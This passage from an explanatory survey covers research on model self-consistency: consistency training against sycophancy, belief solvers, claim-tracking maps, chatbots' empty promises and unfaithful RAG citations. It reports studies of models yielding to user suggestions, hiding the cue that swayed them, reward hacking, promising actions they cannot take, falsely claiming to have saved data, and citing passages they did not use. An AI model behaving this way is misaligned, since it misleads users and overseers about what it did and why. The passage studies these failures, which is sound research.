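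Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model picks the suggested answer. Their method, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), samples many responses to each prompt, 128 in their experiments. Let $p$ be the share that pick the suggested answer when the cue is present, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the share that pick it when the cue is absent. Each response to the wrapped prompt earns a reward of

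$$r=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})(T-p)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the response picks the suggested answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the shares are 40% and 5%, a response that picks the suggested answer earns $-0.35\times0.6=-0.21$, and any other response earns $0.35\times0.4=0.14$. Reinforcement learning then makes the suggested answer rarer. The rewards are zero once the rates match, and they change sign if $p$ falls below 5%, so the model gains nothing by rejecting an answer just because the user suggested it.

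RMCT also does not remove variation unrelated to the cue. If the model dated the station to 1934 in 60% of its answers and to 1943 in the rest, whatever the user said, RMCT would not change those proportions, even though two of its answers would differ 48% of the time.

### How much these methods reduce sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues tested several models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows how often two Google models avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and how often they were right when the user suggested nothing. For comparison, it also gives results for fine-tuning on answers from an older model, GPT-3.5, and for preference training, which teaches the model to prefer its clean answer over its wrapped one.

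| Training | Gemini 2.5 Flash: avoided suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash: accuracy | Gemma 3 27B: avoided suggestion | Gemma 3 27B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 81.4% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 79.5% | 82.3% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Older model's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 79.7% |
| Preference training | 73.0% | 89.6% | 72.5% | 82.9% |

BCT improved Gemini slightly, and the improvement from ACT was within the margin of error. Before training, Gemini picked the suggested wrong answer 14% of the time. It would have picked that answer about 3% of the time through ordinary mistakes, if those were spread evenly over the three wrong options. So the suggestion accounts for about 11 percentage points, and BCT removed roughly 3 of them. Gemma, which was more easily swayed, improved by about 12 points with either method.

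Gautam and colleagues report much larger effects in five smaller open models. AttCT reduced sycophancy to an average of 0.019, on a scale where the model scores 1 before this training. ACT did best on a different test, with 0.03. When a user rejects answer after answer for 20 turns without giving a reason, Gemma 3 27B tends to sound increasingly distressed. ACT and AttCT made this worse, while BCT almost eliminated it. The researchers attribute this to ACT and AttCT matching how the model processes the prompt, whereas the distress develops in the model's own responses.

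Training a model to ignore users' suggestions also has a drawback, since some suggestions are right. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that correct suggestions lose about as much influence as wrong ones.

BCT also trains the model not to mention the cue, because the answer to a clean prompt never mentions it. Imran and colleagues found that when the cue had changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the cue much less often after BCT. A model that still follows the user but no longer mentions doing so gives less honest grounds for its answer. RMCT largely avoided this problem, because its reward depends only on the chosen answer. On new kinds of cue, it reduced sycophancy as much as BCT did in Llama 3.1 8B, and more than BCT did in GPT-OSS 20B. It needed only 64 training questions, compared with about 2,000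 for BCT, but it sampled 256 responses for each question.

For one cue in these experiments, the researchers inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply. The user then asked the model to reason through the question without relying on that reply. Training GPT-OSS 20B with BCT on a different cue made it more likely to repeat the inserted answer.

The experiment treats the model's earlier answer as something to ignore. But a speaker who has made a claim should either keep it or say it was wrong. A model that answered as if its earlier reply didn't exist might be right more often, but it would abandon claims without retracting them. All four methods train the model to match what it would have said in a separate conversation, which may differ from what it has already told this user.

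### Making different claims fit together

A model could ignore every irrelevant cue and still make these three claims about Aldermere:

- The bridge opened in 1931.
- The station opened in 1934.
- The station is older than the bridge.

They cannot all be true. Early systems handled such conflicts with a separate program called a constraint solver. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, stored a model's answers to yes-or-no questions, each with a weight for the model's confidence. They also collected rules, such as "if X is a bird, X is not a fish", and gave each rule a weight. The solver looks for the set of answers with the lowest total penalty,

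$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{changed answers}} w_i\;+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{broken rules}} c_k$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of answer $i$ and $c_k$ is the weight of rule $k$.

Suppose the model's confidence in the three claims is 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, and the rule that they cannot all be true has a weight of 1.

| What the solver does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Keeps all three claims and breaks the rule | 1.0 |
| Rejects "The bridge opened in 1931" | 0.6 |
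| Rejects "The station opened in 1934" | 0.9 |
| Rejects "The station is older than the bridge" | 0.7 |

The solver rejects 1931, which is right because the publisher's correction dates the bridge to 1936. But if the model had been only 55% sure that the station was older, the solver would have rejected that true claim and kept the false date, and the result would have been just as consistent.

Solvers can still improve accuracy on average. True statements never contradict one another, so every conflict includes at least one false one. If the model tends to be less confident in its false answers, the change that overrides the least confidence will usually remove one of them. This works less well when the model has several false beliefs that support one another, perhaps because they all come from the same bad source.

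Kassner and colleagues also included the model's stored answers in its prompts. The model answered that a swallow has gills, but it answered correctly when the prompt included its stored answer that a swallow is not a fish.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) used an entailment model to estimate which answers supported or contradicted each other. On questions about animals and plants, its system, ConCoRD, raised a small model's accuracy score (F1) from 0.83 to 0.91 and the share of applicable rules that the answers obeyed from 83.5% to 92.0%. Neither system changed the model's weights, so the model itself was as likely to give contradictory answers as before.

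Later researchers tried to train agreement into the weights. Pres and colleagues describe the most common method:

1. The model generates answers to a set of related questions.
2. A checker discards the sets of answers that contradict themselves.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the sets that remain.

Suppose the model affirms the three Aldermere claims independently, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. It affirms all three in $0.6\times0.9\times0.7=37.8\%$ of sets, and the checker discards these. In the remaining sets, the model affirms that the bridge opened in 1931 only $(0.6-0.378)/0.622\approx36\%$ of the time, and the other two claims 84% and 52% of the time. The rate falls most for the claim the model was least likely to affirm. If training reproduced these rates and the model still answered each question independently, it would affirm all three claims about 16% of the time,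 so developers would need to repeat the process.

The same approach can spread the effects of a new fact. Developers who teach a model that the bridge opened in 1936 can also train it to reject statements that conflict with this date, such as "The bridge is older than the station". This resembles Krabbe's rule that a speaker who retracts a claim must also retract whatever depended on it. But this method changes the weights during training, whereas a user's correction arrives during a conversation, when the weights are fixed. Pres and colleagues hope that training on many such relations would teach models a general habit of respecting them, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions they have never seen, but they present no experiments that test this.

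### When the model is already sycophantic

If a model's own answers set the standard, training may reinforce whatever is wrong with them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on models they had deliberately given faults. To make models sycophantic, they fine-tuned them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the right answer and the model confirmed it. Many of the models also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. They then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself, including BCT and ACT.

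Sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. On average it rose by 18.8 percentage points with ACT and by 10.0 points with BCT, though the BCT increase was not statistically significant. Both methods sharply reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency disrupts reward hacking because it takes many different forms, whereas agreeing with the user is a single strategy that works almost everywhere.

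Africa and Mani explain the contrast with Irpan and colleagues by how the models behaved before training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well, so training spread good behaviour to the wrapped prompts. In the deliberately sycophantic models, the clean answers were often already sycophantic. This explanation makes sense for methods in which a model chooses among or revises its own replies to a user's proposal. It is less clear for BCT and ACT, because Africa and Mani's example of a clean prompt only asks for the divisor, so there is nobody for the model to agree with. Perhaps the earlier fine-tuning had taught the models to respond with praise and approval whatever the prompt.

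The increase also depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in Llama models that had only been pretrained, but hardly changed in those already tuned to follow instructions and human preferences. Most people use tuned models, so the danger is greatest for developers who apply consistency training early. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed three families of open models through their stages of training and found that sycophancy arises mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers. These developers therefore can't assume that it appears only later, with preference training. Africa and Mani advise developers to reduce sycophancy by other means first, and to test for it again after consistency training.

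## The view that claims should be recorded and checked outside the model

Some researchers want separate software to keep a list of what a language model has told a particular user, strike out withdrawn claims and check each new statement against the rest. Similarly, a bank clerk can honour what a colleague told a customer last week because the bank keeps a file. On this view, the whole system makes the commitment, and the model doesn't have to remember it.

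The transcript already contains every claim, including the withdrawn ones. *Lost with a Map* measured how this affects eight models in dialogues where a user changes a detail of a request. From a model's internal activity at the place where each value entered the dialogue, a simple program could still tell the old value from the new one 87–90% of the time, and the new from the old 89–94% of the time. Both mentions also kept affecting the model's choices. Just after the change, blocking access to the new mention had the larger effect. Four turns later, four of the models depended more on the original mention of the old value, and the other four showed no clear difference, though later turns may have repeated the new value. If a list dropped 1931 as soon as the Aldermere correction arrived, the model would not have to choose between the dates each time.

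### Truth maintenance and dialogue games

In 1979, the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that works alongside a separate reasoning program. The reasoning program reports each conclusion together with its justification, the set of statements that led to it. When the reasoning program gives up an assumption, the truth maintenance system finds the conclusions that depended on it and withdraws those with no other valid justification. This procedure is similar to Krabbe's rule for human debaters.

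Doyle's method needs justifications that a program can read, but people seldom state their reasons for what they say. Formal dialogue games such as Hamblin's avoid the problem by allowing only a few kinds of move, each with a fixed effect on the players' commitment stores. Newer systems combine the two ideas and use a language model to translate ordinary sentences into moves.

### A map of what each claim rests on

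*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model, called the Interpreter, and a conventional program, called the symbolic engine. The Interpreter translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. The engine applies these to a map in which every claim has a record showing who made it, which other records it rests on, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. The table illustrates the operations with an invented discussion of why a ferry closed.

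| Operation | Example | Main effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The ferry's accounts stop in 1936." | Adds an active claim with nothing beneath it |
| Hypothesise | "Perhaps the new bridge killed it off." | Adds an active claim and links it to the claims it rests on |
| Support | "The ferryman complained about the bridge." | Links an existing claim to new evidence |
| Undermine | "It was losing money years earlier." | Marks a claim as weakened and records the evidence against it |
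| Revise | "No, it wasn't the bridge." | Marks a claim as abandoned |
| Expand awareness | "There was a second ferry upstream." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Resolve | "We agree that the flood ended it." | Marks an active claim as resolved |
| Question | "Who owned the ferry?" | Adds an open question but no claim |

A claim is in good standing if it is active or resolved. Before the system accepts a new statement, the engine starts at that statement's record and follows the links down through everything it rests on. If $D^*(c)$ is the set of records it reaches, including the statement's own record $c$, and $S$ is the set of claims in good standing, the statement passes exactly when

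$$D^*(c)\subseteq S$$

A statement fails the check if it has no record, or if any claim it depends on, directly or indirectly, has been weakened or abandoned. The system can then prompt the model to try again, retract the statement or send it to a person for review.

To find what a retraction affects, the engine follows the links upwards. Let $D(a)$ be the records that claim $a$ rests on directly. If someone withdraws claim $b$, the engine first collects the claims that rest directly on $b$, and then repeatedly adds the claims that rest on any it has already collected:

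$$X_0=\{a: b\in D(a)\},\qquad X_{k+1}=X_k\cup\{a: D(a)\cap X_k\neq\varnothing\}$$

The search stops when a round adds nothing. He and colleagues prove that the result contains exactly the claims with a recorded chain of links down to $b$. They also prove that once these claims are set aside, no two remaining claims in good standing have a recorded conflict. Neither search needs a language model, and the time each takes grows at most linearly with the size of the map.

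### The Aldermere conversation on the map

Here is one way the system could record the conversation about the bridge, leaving out the user's unexplained doubt for now.

| Record | Operation | Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observe | The county history says the bridge is steel | |
| 2 | Observe | The county history says it opened in 1931 | |
| 3 | Hypothesise | The bridge is steel | 1 |
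| 4 | Hypothesise | The bridge opened in 1931 | 2 |
| 5 | Observe | The station opened in 1934 | |
| 6 | Hypothesise | The bridge is older than the station | 4, 5 |
| 7 | Observe | The publisher's correction says it opened in 1936 | |
| 8 | Hypothesise | The bridge opened in 1936 | 7 |

After the correction, the Interpreter also issues a Revise operation, which marks record 4 as abandoned. The upward search from record 4 then finds only record 6. If the model later repeats that the bridge is older than the station, the engine goes from record 6 down to record 4 and rejects the statement. "The bridge is steel" still passes, because it depends only on record 1.

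The model, not the engine, has to infer from records 5 and 8 that the station is the older of the two. But the engine can flag in the model's context that record 6 is no longer supported, so the model doesn't have to detect this itself.

The user's "I don't think that's right" is harder to handle. If the Interpreter treats it as a question, 1931 keeps its standing. Undermine doesn't apply, because it requires new evidence and the user has given none. But Revise applies whenever a speaker explicitly contradicts a claim, and the user has arguably done so. The engine would then abandon 1931 even though the user gave no reason, and the model could restore it only by asserting it again as a new record. In one of their experiments, He and colleagues added a rule that keeps a user's claim active when the assistant contradicts it. A system meant to resist sycophancy would also need to protect the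 model's claims when the user contradicts them, for example by requiring a reason before removing a claim.

The check is also stricter than Doyle's system when a claim has more than one source. Suppose a walking guide also describes the bridge as steel, and the Interpreter links record 3 to it as further support. If the publisher withdraws the guide, record 3 fails the check, even though the county history still supports it. The engine can't distinguish evidence that a claim needs from evidence that only adds support, so it flags every claim that has lost any of its recorded support. This rule is reasonable for issuing a warning but too strict for retracting a claim automatically.

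The check is also too lenient in one respect. Two claims that rest only on each other both pass if nobody has challenged either. A truth maintenance system would reject this circle because it doesn't lead back to any assumption.

### Tests with structured updates

He and colleagues mostly tested whether the map helps a model answer questions. In FactConsolidation, part of the MemoryAgentBench benchmark, the system receives a list of between 455 and 18,332 numbered facts, and later entries replace 35–40% of them. The system must then answer questions using the current values. Single-hop questions require one fact, and multi-hop questions require several linked facts, such as those needed to name the capital of the country where a particular sport began. In ReviseQA, a model receives a set of premises and a conclusion. The premises change seven times, and after each change the model must judge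 whether the conclusion holds.

The main runs did not use the Interpreter because the engine received structured updates. For FactConsolidation, 37 hand-written templates turned the facts into records. The table compares the map with ordinary retrieval. On FactConsolidation, ordinary retrieval could return outdated facts along with current ones. The ReviseQA columns show the share of 930 scenarios in which the model answered correctly after all seven changes.

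| Model answering | Single-hop, retrieval | Single-hop, map | Multi-hop, retrieval | Multi-hop, map | ReviseQA, retrieval | ReviseQA, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
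| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

Single-hop accuracy rose from 0.46–0.95 to 0.94–0.98, and the weakest model gained the most. To find out why, He and colleagues ran the same retrieval method on a list without the outdated facts. This alone brought Qwen2.5-7B to 0.93 on single-hop questions, but only to 0.12 on multi-hop ones. The rest of the multi-hop gain came from following links between facts that share a person, place or thing. The largest gains in the table therefore support keeping an up-to-date list more than tracking each claim's premises, since these links don't connect conclusions to their premises. ReviseQA comes closer to testing premise tracking, because the map supplies the conclusion's recorded premises, and the gains are smaller there.

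He and colleagues tested the search for affected claims on maps with the correct links already filled in, using 64 cases from a set of fictional investigation files. Collecting only the claims that rested directly on the withdrawn one gave the complete answer in 13 cases, while following the links all the way gave it in all 64. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when given just the relevant chain, and 61 when given the whole file of about 51,000 tokens. The engine's main advantage here is that its answer is guaranteed to follow from the links and takes less than a microsecond.

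### Tests on raw text

In other runs, GPT-4o served as the Interpreter, working from raw text. On ReviseQA, the results stayed within 2.3 percentage points of those with structured updates. GPT-4o removed a premise in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that called for it. On the two shorter FactConsolidation lists, the three open models scored within 1.5 points of their earlier results. This is encouraging, but each entry in those lists states one fact in a plain sentence.

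Long conversations were harder. GPT-4o extracted 53,222 statements from 20 conversations in a benchmark called BEAM and retired 18,696 of them as outdated. The map helped slightly on the questions it was meant for, those whose evidence included something the conversation later revised. On these, the five models averaged 0.249 out of 1 with the map and 0.202 with retrieval. When nothing had been revised, they averaged 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with retrieval.

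A smaller test checked the Interpreter's choice of operations in a 13-turn conversation between engineers, which the researchers had written. Given the definitions and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 identified exactly the right operations on 63% of turns, but only 30% of the time on the four turns where a claim's standing changed or a new possibility came up. GPT-4o did best on those four turns, at 50%. Newer models would probably do better, but a record of commitments is useful only if the system gets such turns right.

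The Interpreter also uses many tokens when it first reads raw text. It used about 97,000 to record a 6,000-token list, because it compared each new fact with earlier ones. Answering from the map takes far shorter prompts than rereading the list, so after about 16 questions the system had saved as many tokens as it had used to record the list.

These experiments measure answers to questions and the search for affected claims. They don't measure how often the check on new statements would correctly stop a bad one or wrongly stop a good one.

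### Records that models keep for themselves

A simpler design would have the language model maintain the record as well. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform that works this way, described in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. It follows a dialogue game that the computer scientist Henry Prakken described in 2006, with six moves: claim, ask why, concede, retract, give a reason and ask a question. A prompted model labels each sentence with a move. The platform uses further prompts to check whether a claim is already in the speaker's commitment store, whether the speaker has retracted anything and, if so, which claims to remove. Debaters lose if they retract their opening claim or concede their opponent's.

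The store lists claims without linking them to each other. If a debater retracts a claim, the prompts remove the propositions that the model identifies as retracted, but no rule removes the reasons given for that claim or the conclusions drawn from it. The store also omits a new claim if the model wrongly judges that it repeats an old one. For example, a model that treated "opened in 1936" as a repeat of "opened in 1931" would lose the correction.

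The platform recorded 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine systems based on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. People who read excerpts rated all nine systems as more persuasive than any of the students. When debaters were ranked by who won under the rules, a student came first and students took half of the top ten places. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' fluency hides weaker arguments. They may be right, but each model also judged whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model that never reported doing either could not lose. The prompts also listed conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves. A commitment store should therefore be kept by someone who doesn't benefit from leaving out retractions.

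*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) shows that a small model can be bad at keeping its own record. In the paper's dialogues, a user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Varshney and Yadav asked an untrained Llama-3.1-8B to list the current and withdrawn rules in a ledger before each reply. The ledger matched the true state 0.3% of the time. The model left out rules, invented others and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty. Keeping the ledger also reduced the share of current rules it followed from 79% to 59% and raised its rate of following withdrawn rules from 11% to 16%.

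Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the ledger and compared it with the untrained model, which used a perfect ledger supplied by a program. They made this comparison on a separate set of dialogues that included unfamiliar kinds of rules.

| Set-up | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still followed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no ledger | 80% | 13% |
| Untrained, perfect ledger of current rules | 88% | 15% |
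| Untrained, perfect ledger that also lists withdrawn rules | 87% | 38% |
| Trained to keep its own ledger | 85% | 25% |
| The same, plus training against following withdrawn rules | 83% | 9% |

On familiar kinds of rule, the trained model wrote a perfect ledger 92% of the time, but it still followed withdrawn rules more often than the untrained model. Only the last stage of training fixed this, by contrasting replies that followed a withdrawn rule with replies that didn't. The model also followed withdrawn rules nearly three times as often with the perfect ledger as with no ledger when the ledger listed them under a heading with an instruction not to follow them.

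These are formatting rules, and a larger model may not be so easily misled. But the result shows why a system should check what the model writes after the model has consulted the record, because a note that 1931 is wrong might make it more likely to write 1931.

Rewriting the whole record at every step can also spoil answers that were already right. *Lost with a Map* tested this with five models that search a database for a simulated user. When a model had to list all the user's current requirements before each search, 35–39% of its searches matched those requirements exactly, up from 32% without the list. But this step spoiled about half of the searches that would otherwise have been right. A more selective program used the model's internal activity to identify which requirements mattered, took their values from the user's own words and otherwise left the search alone. With this program,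 62% of searches were exactly right, and 97% of those that were already right stayed right. Even when searches were built from the true requirements, the models completed only 42% of the tasks, so much of the failure had causes other than errors in the record.

### Standing by a claim and keeping a promise

To stand by a claim, a system only has to be consistent when someone next uses it, but a promise to act may require it to do something while nobody is using it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that a chatbot has no means of keeping, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow" from a program that runs only when the user writes. Such a promise is empty when the chatbot makes it, so a checker can detect it immediately.

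In one study, researchers sent 293 requests for later action to four open models with 8 to 14 billion weights. When the models had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages, 45.9% of their replies failed. Most of the failures were empty promises, and the rest were false claims to have done something. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 4.4% of the time, though it also judged its own replies.

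Telling the open models what they could and couldn't do reduced their failure rate to 25.0%. A separate checker, which found bad promises and had the model rewrite them, reduced it to about 3%. Human reviewers agreed with only 69% of the failures the checker flagged in a sample, so some were false alarms. Excluding these, Tang and colleagues estimate that at least 31.5% of the original replies failed.

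When the models had a scheduler, telling them about it did not change their failure rate. The rewriting method still helped, but only by removing the promise. The model would have had to use the scheduler to keep it.

A list of claims therefore can't fulfil a promise. But both obligations apply when a user corrects a chatbot and it replies, "I'll remember that next time." To stand by the correction in a later conversation, the system has to save it now. When Tang and colleagues gave the models a tool for saving information, the models still claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved something when they hadn't used the tool.

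### Missing claims and false records

The guarantees in Grounded Continuation apply to the map, and the map's accuracy depends on how well the Interpreter reads the conversation. If the Interpreter never links "older than the station" to 1931, the search for affected claims will miss that claim. The Interpreter may also miss a contradiction that nobody points out. Under the rules for Observe, if a user mentions in passing that the bridge opened in 1936, the engine can add that date as a new claim and leave 1931 active, so that the map contains two opening dates and no recorded conflict between them.

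Some claims may never enter the record. Tang and colleagues' detector found promises in only 69% of the replies that human reviewers said contained one, and factual claims are more common than promises and often harder to spot. The check by He and colleagues treats an unrecorded claim as ungrounded, which is cautious but would block new claims even when they are true. If the system instead records each new claim as the model makes it, the claim can pass the next check just because it is now recorded. The program that matches a new sentence to a record can also make mistakes, and the proofs assume that it doesn't.

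A complete record can also be consistently false. FactConsolidation includes false facts so that models can't answer from parametric memory. In one entry, rugby union began in India, and in another, India's capital is Grosseto, an Italian town, instead of New Delhi. A system that follows the record will answer "Grosseto" when asked for the capital of India. Likewise, if the publisher had never corrected the county history, 1931 would have passed every check.

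The map would still help a company explain where the date came from, because it would show that 1931 was based on the county history. But the Interpreter works out these links from what the model wrote, so the map would look the same if the model had recalled the date from its training and added the county history afterwards.

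## Does a citation show what the answer was based on?

A model that learned in training that the Aldermere bridge opened in 1931 can write the date first and then cite the county history because it gives the same date. A reader can use the citation to check the date, but it doesn't show what the answer was based on, because the model would have written 1931 without the county history. This may not trouble advocates of retrieval, who mainly want readers to be able to check claims, but a record of what each claim was based on would be wrong if it listed the county history for this one.

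### Support without use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes citation support from citation faithfulness. It defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. If a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a page that confirms this, the text is the same whether the answer came from the page or from the model's training. A model that drew the answer from its training and only searched for the word "Berlin" might also cite a page about the city's nightlife.

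The definition has two testable consequences. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach the same answer in another way. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant material affects the citations of Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights trained to answer from documents. The model attaches each citation to an exact phrase in its answer, usually two to four tokens long. The researchers copied one such phrase, for example "Emperor penguin", to the end of another document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had earlier classed it as relevant without citing it, and 55% if the model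 had cited it for something else.

The paper summarises this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is too strong. The 57% is how often the model cited a document after a phrase was planted in it, and the share of ordinary citations that misreport what the model based its answer on could be much lower. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may have kept its original citation and added one to the altered document. Wallat and colleagues note that the test assumes the added words don't change how the model reaches its answer, but they did not check this.

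### Planting four words

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and allowed it exactly one citation per sentence. In one case they asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight". The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then added four words of this answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

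To find out how much of this the planted words cause, Khan and Bhuyan run a control without them and subtract:

$$\text{effect of planting}=P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cites the passage}\mid\text{not planted})$$

In their main test, the researchers plant the four words in a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite. The control rate must then be zero, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model repeats its original answer since the researchers always take its most probable token. The effect of planting was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, 14.8% on HAGRID and 2.9% on RAGTruth. RAGTruth has longer answers than the other three datasets and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia, but four datasets are too few to tell which difference matters.

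The control matters more when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting only citations for the planted sentence gives an effect of 11–20%. The model cites the altered passage somewhere in the new answer 79–90% of the time, but that rate doesn't measure the effect of the planted words. Without them, the rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the answer cited.

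A more charitable reading is that a model that cites a passage once the words are in it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but have not checked by hand how often it applies. It doesn't seem a good defence in the Ledger case, where the model dropped a passage that stated the fact outright in favour of a sentence fragment. However, the model was allowed only one citation, and it might have kept the better source if it could have cited both.

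Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, whose developers had trained them from the same Qwen model with rewards mainly for correct answers. Search-R1 and ReSearch followed the planted words about as often as the original model. R-Search followed them slightly more often on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points. The samples were large enough that the tests would probably have detected an improvement of seven points. We would expect this lack of improvement, since the rewards didn't depend on citations. However, the experiment gave the agents fixed passages, so they may cite more faithfully when they run their own searches.

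### Changing the fact in every passage

The planting test shows what attracts a citation, but not where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test the answer itself:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. The researchers find a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, but not in the question.
3. They replace it with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
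4. They ask again. If the model reports the false number, they count the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original, they count it as coming from memory. They discard most answers that contain both numbers or neither.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when the passages dated the founding of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model still answered 1037 and cited two of them.

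The table shows results for six models on one set of factual questions. Most false dates are 18 to 40 years from the true date. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
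| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, presumably because they have memorized more. Llama relied on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model closest in size, so training matters too. Models with 3 billion or more weights cited passages for nearly all their claims, whether or not they had used those passages.

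The rates depend heavily on how far the researchers move the date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 8.5% to 17.6%. Abbas and colleagues point out that it is reasonable for a model to refuse to move an event by 150 years. The small changes therefore give the best estimate of how often these models ignore the text they are given.

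The result also depends on how thoroughly the passages were edited. In an earlier version, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date in the passages, flagged it as apparently wrong, and also gave the date learned in training. These answers are more useful than ones that give only one date. Abbas and colleagues count them as coming from the passages because they assert the false date.

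### Why checking for support doesn't help

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether four entailment models of the kind that score citations could tell which claims came from memory. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most common kind of checker scored a claim from the passages higher than one from memory only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, even when it read just the cited passage.

The researchers explain that a model answering from memory chooses a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim wherever the claim came from. This is a good reason to expect even a perfect checker to fail on ordinary passages, but it can't explain the failure in their experiment. They had removed the true date from every passage, so none of the passages the model cited for its claims from memory contained the date it gave. A perfect checker would have caught these claims. The checkers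 apparently overlooked a wrong date in a passage on the right subject. Better checkers could avoid this mistake, but they still couldn't tell where a claim came from when the passage and the model's memory agree.

A better method was to measure how much the passages change the model's certainty about the date. If the model is already certain without them, the date is more likely to come from memory. This method ranked the two kinds of claim correctly 79% of the time on average. It was still a poor warning system, because even at its best, more than half of the claims it flagged as coming from memory came from the passages.

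A model may know a fact and still take it from the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original date without any passages for 220 of its claims, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. With the original passages, its memory and the text agreed, and either might have been enough to produce the answer. Similarly, a person who remembers a date and also looks it up has two grounds for it, and citing the book wouldn't misreport them.

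### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that answered it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated document of the same form. After writing the answer, the model either opened a bracket to cite the document or ended the sentence with a full stop. The researchers copied activations from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's preference:

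$$\text{score}=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unrelated}}}{d_{\text{relevant}}-d_{\text{unrelated}}}$$

Here $d$ is the model's score for the bracket minus its score for the full stop. If $d$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the unrelated one, and copying one activation raises $d$ from −4 to −2, that activation accounts for a quarter of the difference.

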